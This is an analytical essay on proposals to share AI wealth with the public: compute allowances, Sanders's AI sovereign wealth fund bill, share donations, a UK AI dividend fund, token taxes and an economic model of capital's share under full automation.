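Free land saved homesteaders only a small part of the cost of a farm, and many people with free compute would still lack what they need to earn money from it, such as customers, data and technical skill. In a Stanford survey that Voltage Park cites, 51 percent of organizations named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, compared with 45 percent for money and other resources. The survey was about organizations' safeguards, so it is only indirect evidence about how individuals would make a living. NAIRR's new center will provide training and technical help along with computing time.

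Unlike land, compute can make up for some of the skills its owner lacks, because it can run an AI model. Altman described founders in India who hoped to write one prompt and have AI build the software and handle customer support and legal work. As models improve, the lesson that a grant needs separate training applies less to compute.

If everyone receives a compute allowance, selling the work of AI agents will not pay well. Suppose an agent can keep a small shop's accounts for $10 of compute a month. The first person to sell this service might charge $200. Once thousands of others have the same allowance and agent, competition will push the price toward $10, and most of the benefit will go to the shops. The people who still earn a good income will have something scarce, such as a license, a good reputation or loyal customers.

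People who are good with AI agents may also have far more compute than anyone else. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman on a possible future in which everyone becomes much richer, but people who are good with agents and "get a lot of compute together" become trillionaires. Brockman, OpenAI's president, hopes instead that everyone will have access and people will advance on merit. An equal allowance of compute would give everyone a start, but it would not keep the largest users from buying far more.

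### Cash instead of compute

The case against granting compute is that people who want it can buy it with cash. A person with $100 can buy $100 of compute, pay for car repairs or do some of both. Someone who receives $100 of compute and sells it gets $100 minus the cost of selling. If they can't sell it, they may be left with something they barely want.

Supporters can reply that cash may buy little compute in a shortage. Altman told the BlackRock summit that when there is too little compute, either the price rises until compute "goes to rich people" or society has to plan who gets it. Suppose the rent for a chip rises from $2 an hour to $10. A $100 payment that used to buy 50 hours now buys 10, while a guaranteed right to 50 hours is worth $500. To match the guarantee with cash, a government would have to pay five times as much. It could honor the guarantee at no extra cost if it already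 owned the chips or had a long contract at a fixed price.

This is a good reply, but it supports granting compute as insurance. The guarantee is valuable only if the government reserves capacity in advance, which leaves less for other buyers until companies build more. The guarantee also helps little if prices keep falling. No land program offers a real test, since settlers in the West could often buy public land at a fixed price.

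Compute might also give people bargaining power. Girishankar points out that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects in one quarter of 2025, which lets communities make demands. But that power comes from being able to obstruct construction, and a town could use it to demand money instead of compute. According to CSIS, data center growth in Virginia raised the average monthly electricity bill by $11 even after regulators stepped in to protect households. A family there might prefer $132 a year to cheap computing time at the local college.

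Small customers may need protection even when they have money. In the 19th century, railroads charged farmers in towns with a single line up to twice as much per unit of weight as for longer trips on routes with competition, according to Brookings. In 1887 Congress created a commission to prevent unfair preferences. If AI companies refused to serve some buyers or overcharged them, a similar ban on unfair preferences would address this directly, and cash would then be enough. The railroad precedent therefore supports fair access much more strongly than it supports free compute.

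The case for public compute is stronger for researchers who test AI systems for dangers. They need a lot of capacity at once, their work benefits people who do not pay for it, and buying computing time from the companies they are investigating could compromise their independence. The Californian agency's recommendation relies partly on this argument.

Altman has also suggested that a claim on compute would grow with the technology, saying that people would own "part of the productivity" (Business Insider, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). Whether the claim grows in value depends on exactly what people own. The table compares four claims, each worth $100 a year today. It assumes Altman's tenfold yearly price drop, and the other rates are invented.

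| Claim | Assumption | Yearly value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of answers of today's quality | Price falls tenfold each year | $0.10 |
| 50 hours on today's chips | A tenth of the chips fail and rents fall 30 percent a year | $31 |
| Cash | No inflation | $100 |
| A fixed fraction of all AI compute | Its total rental value grows 50 percent a year | $338 |

The first two claims lose most of their money value because the technology improves. Cash does better, since its owner can buy AI at the new, lower price. Only a claim to a fraction of the total grows, and only if someone keeps buying chips and paying for electricity on the recipients' behalf. If companies had to do this for free, the grant would work like a tax on their capacity. If recipients had to pay their share of the costs, they would be much like investors in a data center company.

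Altman seems to have moved in that direction. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him as wanting an ownership share in whatever AI creates, and Weeks reports that he now favors collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". If compute became very cheap, a compute allowance would have almost no resale value, while shares in companies that used compute profitably could still pay a dividend.

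## Sharing AI income and ownership

Altman turned from compute to company shares, and in 2026 an American senator, an investor, a British member of parliament and President Trump also suggested ways for the public to own part of the AI industry or share in its income.

| Plan | Source of funds | Holder | Payout | Right to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | New shares equal to half of each large AI company | A US government fund | Up to 5 percent of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves it | Citizens hold no shares, and no payout may require the fund to sell any |
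| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Possibly donated shares | A public fund | A stake in AI growth for every citizen | Depends on the form of the stake |
| Gerstner's donations | Shares that companies choose to give away | Depends on the gift; children's investment accounts are one option | Whatever the donated shares earn | In the children's accounts, not before age 18 |
| Byrne's UK fund | Part of the private value that public assets help to create | A permanent public fund | Returns to the public | The fund holds the assets, so individuals have none to sell |

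### The plans and their status

The most detailed plan is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares, giving the Treasury half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

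Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but companies would have to make smaller transfers later. Whenever a company issued more shares, for example to pay its employees, it would have to give the government the same number to keep the public's half from shrinking. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate the AI part.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose representatives for each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval. Sanders wants the public to have a say over AI as well as income from it. Roll Call quotes him as saying that people need "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI.

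In mid-August the legislative tracker BillTrack50 listed only one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee in June. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it. However, Schena (2026), a specialist in sovereign wealth funds, reports in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favored making AI companies transfer half of their stock to such a fund.

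OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would include citizens with no investments. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares and that Anthropic was not taking part. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the government a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). But Cameron cites a more recent report that Altman privately denied having such a plan, so it is unclear whether the offer still stands.

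Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a basic income. He suggested universal capital accounts as another possibility.

Brad Gerstner, a technology investor, favors having AI companies donate shares voluntarily. He earlier campaigned for Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. Under current rules, these accounts may hold only funds that track broad indexes of American shares, so someone would have to sell donated AI shares and deposit the proceeds. Donations also let companies decide how much to give. Giving every American $1,000 in shares would cost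 $340 billion.

President Trump has shown interest but has not produced a plan. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and Vice President JD Vance indicated support for government stakes in AI companies. In an October interview that Cameron quotes, Trump said of a stake in AI companies, "I might. Maybe I could do that." In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Schena reports little progress. The administration has instead made about 30 deals, worth $27 billion in total, for stakes in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. The income from these stakes goes to the government and is not set aside for any particular use.

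The British Labour MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. It would claim part of the gain when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company, rather than taking half of every company. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) gives electricity as an example. Companies such as Microsoft have been offered grid connections as late as 2033, so an earlier date would be worth a lot to them. The government could ask for part of that gain in return.

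Byrne would build on Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in British AI companies and aims to earn a return for taxpayers. Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* puts the fund at £500 million, or about £7 per person. In September, Byrne was still making his case and warned against repeating the country's mistakes with North Sea oil (Politics Home, *Senior Labour MP Says UK Must Not Repeat North Sea Oil Mistakes*, 2026). Britain spent its oil revenue as it came in, while Norway saved much of its own. By late October, the government was considering requiring data centers to invest in local communities (Collins, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, 2026). That would benefit a data center's neighbors, whereas Byrne wants a fund for the whole country.

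### What half of the AI industry could pay

A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 percent yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct:

0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030

The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends. If the government's half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Private investors would receive equal dividends on the other half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion.

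Few technology companies pay dividends on that scale. Cameron points out that they usually reinvest their profits, and says the promised 5 percent is about ten times the typical rate. If the rate were 0.5 percent, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or $103 per person. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

Cameron argues that the government therefore cannot both keep control of the companies and spend the proceeds, because it would have to sell shares to raise money. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. The argument is right about companies that reinvest everything, but an established company can pay large dividends while its owners keep their votes. The fund's board members could also push for dividends, although this would leave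 the companies less to spend on chips and research.

The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before any takeover. The bill lets the government's board members put public goals ahead of profit even when this hurts other shareholders, which would make the shares less attractive. If prices fell by 30 percent as a result, a 5 percent payout would drop to about $720 per person.

The government would get the shares for free, so it would have no purchase money to lose. But the public would own half of each company and would bear half of any fall in its value, although the press release says the companies would bear any losses. The payout could also drop quickly, because the bill bases it on the fund's average value over a single year. If share prices halved and stayed there, the maximum payout would soon halve too. Under Alaska's five-year average, the first draw to include a full year at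 the lower prices would be only 10 percent smaller.

The plan would transfer wealth between households as well as from billionaires to everyone else. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per American. Someone with $10,000 of AI shares in a pension account would lose $5,000 and gain a $20,600 claim on the fund. Someone with $100,000 would lose $50,000, gain the same claim and end up worse off. The break-even holding is about $41,000, assuming that share prices did not react and that a claim on a public fund is as valuable as owning the shares. The second assumption is generous, since Congress would decide each year how much to pay out.

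### Why income could shift to the owners of machines

A payment of $1,000 is small next to a wage. Some economists expect AI to reduce workers' share of national income, perhaps to almost nothing. The distribution of capital would then matter much more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model to compare policies for such an economy.

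In the model, production needs physical capital, K, which includes buildings, equipment, chips and robots. It also needs cognitive work, S, which tells the machines what to do. People or AI software can supply the cognitive work. In one version of the model, total output is

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

where α sets the weight on capital and θ is less than zero. A negative θ means that each input is of little use without the other. A delivery company with 100 vans gains nothing from a thousand extra drivers.

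The share of income that goes to the owners of physical capital is

capital share = α × (K ÷ Y)^θ

With α = ½ and θ = −1 (chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple), this becomes S ÷ (K + S). In the table, physical capital stays at 100 while cognitive work increases.

| Cognitive work | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 180 | 90% |
| 9,900 | 198 | 99% |

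Output can never exceed 200, however much cognitive work is available, because there are too few machines. Once software can drive a van, the delivery company can copy the software at little cost, but it still needs another van to make more deliveries. Whoever owns the vans can therefore keep nearly all of the income. Growiec and colleagues expect the same across the economy once AI can do every essential task. The share of total income from human work would shrink toward zero, and eventually so would the share from AI software.

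The result depends on full automation. If people were still needed for some essential tasks, their work would limit total output, and they would keep a substantial share of income even as AI did everything else.

It also requires cognitive work to keep growing faster than physical capital, but Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If S settled at nine times K in the example above, capital's share would stop at 90 percent. The economic model also leaves out land and energy, and it assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to production. A company with the only really good AI system might charge far more than that, and software's share of income would then be larger than the economic model predicts.

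Still, even a capital share of 90 percent would leave most people poor unless they owned capital or received some of its income. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor universal basic capital, which spreads ownership, or a basic income that is financed by a tax on capital and rises with capital income. They find that a consumption tax would also reduce inequality, but by less than a tax aimed at capital.

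A fixed payment would not keep up with rising incomes. Suppose average income is $60,000 and everyone receives $12,000 a year, or 20 percent of the average. If average income grew by 10 percent a year and the payment stayed the same, the payment would equal less than 8 percent of the average after ten years. Inflation eroded much of the value of Iran's cash payments, but this payment would fall relative to average income even without inflation.

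Growiec and colleagues suspect that capital ownership would be more durable than a tax. Under a tax, the original owners still control the capital and can move it abroad, understate its value, or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative. A public shareholder can also face similar pressure.

### Whether an equal payment reduces inequality

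An equal payment to everyone reduces inequality as Growiec and colleagues measure it, because they first divide each income by the mean. They claim instead that a basic income does not affect inequality by itself, since adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged. That is true of absolute variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is not the measure they use.

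Take two people with incomes of $20,000 and $80,000. The mean is $50,000, and each of them is $30,000 away from it. If both receive another $10,000, the mean rises to $60,000 and each is still $30,000 away, so the absolute variance is the same. But the gap from the mean has fallen from 60 percent of average income to 50 percent. The relative variance is the square of this figure, so it falls from

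0.6² = 0.36 to 0.5² = 0.25

In general, if average income is μ, paying everyone T multiplies relative variance by (μ ÷ (μ + T))². The Gini coefficient also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25 in this example. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change slightly.

The example assumes that the money comes from outside, as oil revenue might. If the government instead taxed both incomes at 20 percent and shared the proceeds equally, the two people would end up with $26,000 and $74,000, and relative variance would fall to 0.23. A tax mainly on the richer person would reduce it further. Growiec and colleagues are therefore right that financing matters a great deal, and the mistake does not undermine their case for taxing capital. But correcting it implies that Alaska's equal dividends reduce relative inequality even before we consider who would otherwise have received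 the oil money.

### Whether people should be able to sell their stake

Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to transfer their basic capital or accumulate other people's. Otherwise, they write, the effect of basic capital on income inequality "would collapse". They make this claim in one sentence and do not model what would happen if people could sell their capital.

The historical record is mixed on whether people keep assets they are free to sell. Many Russians sold their privatization vouchers for a few dollars, and some Native American families lost their allotments once they were free to sell. But families in Buenos Aires mostly kept their plots after the ban on sales ended, and the Homestead Act's effect on equality took decades to disappear. People seem more likely to keep a home they use than a paper asset they do not understand. AI shares are closer to vouchers,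 though a share in a large fund with a published price and a regular dividend would be much easier to value than a Russian voucher was in 1992.

A ban on selling stakes prevents sales that can help the owner as well as sales that hurt them. Suppose a stake pays $1,000 a year and is worth $20,000. An owner who sells it at that price to pay off a $20,000 loan at 10 percent interest gives up $1,000 a year in income but saves $2,000 a year in interest. If the owner instead sells it to a dealer for $5,000, they lose $15,000.

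If wages disappeared, the case for banning people from selling their stakes in AI would be stronger than the historical record alone suggests, at least for stakes large enough to live on. A homesteader who sold the farm could still look for a job, but after full automation, someone who had sold their stake and spent the money might have no other income.

A ban on transferring shares would not stop the managers of a fund from looting it, as some did in Czechoslovakia. It also would not prevent inequality in people's other assets. If the public held half of all capital in equal, untransferable shares, a few families could still accumulate the other half. The equal shares would give everyone a minimum income without limiting how much more the richest could receive.

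### Compute permits and token taxes

Growiec and colleagues also consider a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries would agree to limit the total production of compute and robots. Governments would auction tradable permits to build them and give the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so they would find it harder to hide the income or move it abroad.

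The timing of the revenue would depend on how long permits lasted. If they were permanent, the government would collect money only when it sold new ones, and could spend it as quickly as Alaska spent its first big payment for drilling rights. If companies had to renew their permits every year, the revenue would be more like rent and could support a regular dividend. That revenue would also give the government a financial reason to set the limit at whatever level raised the most money, even if another level were safer.

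A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality even more than a capital tax in the short run, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. They expect it to become almost useless later. Suppose AI software earns 20 percent of national income and the government takes a tenth of that, or 2 percent. If software's share fell to 1 percent, the same tax would raise only 0.1 percent of national income. Revenue in dollars would rise only if the economy had grown more than 20-fold.

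This forecast relies on the model's prediction that software will earn little. If a few companies kept control of the best AI models, a token tax might keep raising a lot of money. Companies that own both AI models and chips could avoid the tax by charging little for software and more for hardware.

### AI shares compared with oil

Supporters of AI wealth funds often cite Alaska and Norway, but those governments already owned or controlled the oil that paid for their funds. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes this objection to Sanders's plan. The bill's rationale is that AI is also a public resource, because companies built it from humanity's books, art, research and computer code. That is a reason to give the public a share, but it does not show that the share should be half. It is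 also hard to reconcile with paying only Americans, since people all over the world created the material.

Oil also stays where it is. A tax may discourage exploration, but a company cannot take Prudhoe Bay to another country. An AI company can move its headquarters and researchers abroad and build its next data center there. Under the Senate bill, a company that moved abroad through a merger would generally still count as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new company, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. These rules would cover a move made mostly on paper, but they would not stop someone from founding a new AI company in Canada.

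The $200 million threshold creates a similar problem at home. A company with $199 million in AI sales would keep all of its shares, while one with $201 million would have to issue enough to give the government half. Companies just below the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing for a while, and investors would pay less for a start-up if they expected to lose half of it once it succeeded.

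Some taxes are harder to escape by moving. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Mark Garman, a retired Berkeley academic, that would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales within the country, so moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes. Data centers are also hard to move once built, though their chips wear out within years and the owner can install the replacements elsewhere.

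AI share prices are volatile, but so are oil prices, and Alaska and Norway deal with this by investing oil revenue in a broad portfolio. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that Norway's fund owns parts of thousands of companies and is worth more than $390,000 per citizen. Sanders's fund would be worth about a twentieth as much per person and would start with shares in only one industry. It could not sell those shares to pay dividends, and the bill has no rule for gradually exchanging them for others. If AI companies turned out to be worth much less than investors think, the fund would have few other assets to draw on.

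Foreign ownership is a greater problem for countries without leading AI companies. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, income from foreign-owned capital leaves the country. The country is then poorer and its government has less to tax, although domestic inequality can look lower because the missing income would have gone mostly to rich residents. The New Statesman complains that Britain lacks the domestic AI capability even to begin a debate like the American one about taking a stake. Byrne's plan partly avoids this problem, since Britain can charge a foreign company for a grid connection or access to public data without owning any of it. The cost of building elsewhere limits how much Britain can charge.

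### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns half of an AI company also buys its products, taxes it, investigates it and writes its safety rules. DeHaven argues that a government in this position cannot be neutral. Zuckerman worries that AI companies may welcome a public stake because it would protect them from regulation and competition.

The public would have mixed interests as well. Suppose a safety rule would reduce AI companies' dividends by $40 billion a year. Sanders's fund would lose $20 billion, or about $59 per person. The rule would be worth having if it prevented more than $59 of harm per person, but voters would notice a smaller check more easily than an accident the rule had prevented.

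The Senate bill includes rules to limit this danger. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill does not list large dividends as a goal. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The fund could not bail out a failing AI company, although Congress could still do so with other money. These rules make the commission more likely to put safety first, but they also reduce the chance that the fund would pay $1,000 a year.

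They create another difficulty because the government would have representatives on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that opposes the bill, points out that these representatives would have the same goals and tend to vote the same way. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts anyone could enforce this. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would reveal some coordination but not what board members said to each other in private.

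Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI would not simply regulate it. A law can apply equally to every company, including foreign ones in which the fund has no shares. Sanders replies that ownership gives the public a say in decisions before they do harm, and that AI companies spend heavily against politicians who try to restrain them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) also argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Regulation alone is vulnerable to AI companies' political spending, but the same companies could try to influence who sits on the commission.

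Norway avoids much of this conflict because its oil fund invests only abroad. A fund that owned non-voting shares in AI companies would also avoid some of it, but would give up the control that Sanders considers essential. Politicians might still protect the companies to preserve the dividend.

### Who could stop the payments

Sanders's bill protects the fund much better than it protects the payout. It provides that 5 percent of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, which in American budgeting permits Congress to provide money but does not provide any. Congress would have to pass a further law each year, and it could choose to spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of checks. If it failed to agree, people would get nothing, while the shares stayed in the fund. Alaska's legislature has had the same choice since the 2017 court ruling, and it has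 repeatedly paid less than the formula calls for.

The fund's protection would be weaker than Alaska's, because the rule against forcing the sale of AI shares would be an ordinary law, not part of a constitution. A later Congress could repeal it and sell all the shares.

Congress could protect the payout better by approving it permanently, as it has with Social Security pensions. Those continue unless Congress passes a law to change them, so a deadlock leaves the payments in place. The payout would still be limited to what the companies paid in dividends. A future Congress could reduce it, but members would have to vote openly for the cut.

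OpenAI's public wealth fund and Byrne's dividend fund would need similar rules. Calling a fund permanent does not protect its assets or payments, particularly in Britain, where one Parliament cannot stop the next from changing the law. If a basic income is financed by capital taxes, token taxes or compute permits, a later legislature could lower the tax or spend the revenue on something else.

Shares in individual accounts are the hardest for a legislature to take back. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so Congress could not simply redirect the shares as it could money in a public fund. It could still tax the income or stop making new deposits, and donors could stop giving. An 18-year-old who gained full control of a Trump Account could also lose the stake by selling the investments and spending the money, while a citizen with an interest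 in a public fund would have nothing to sell.
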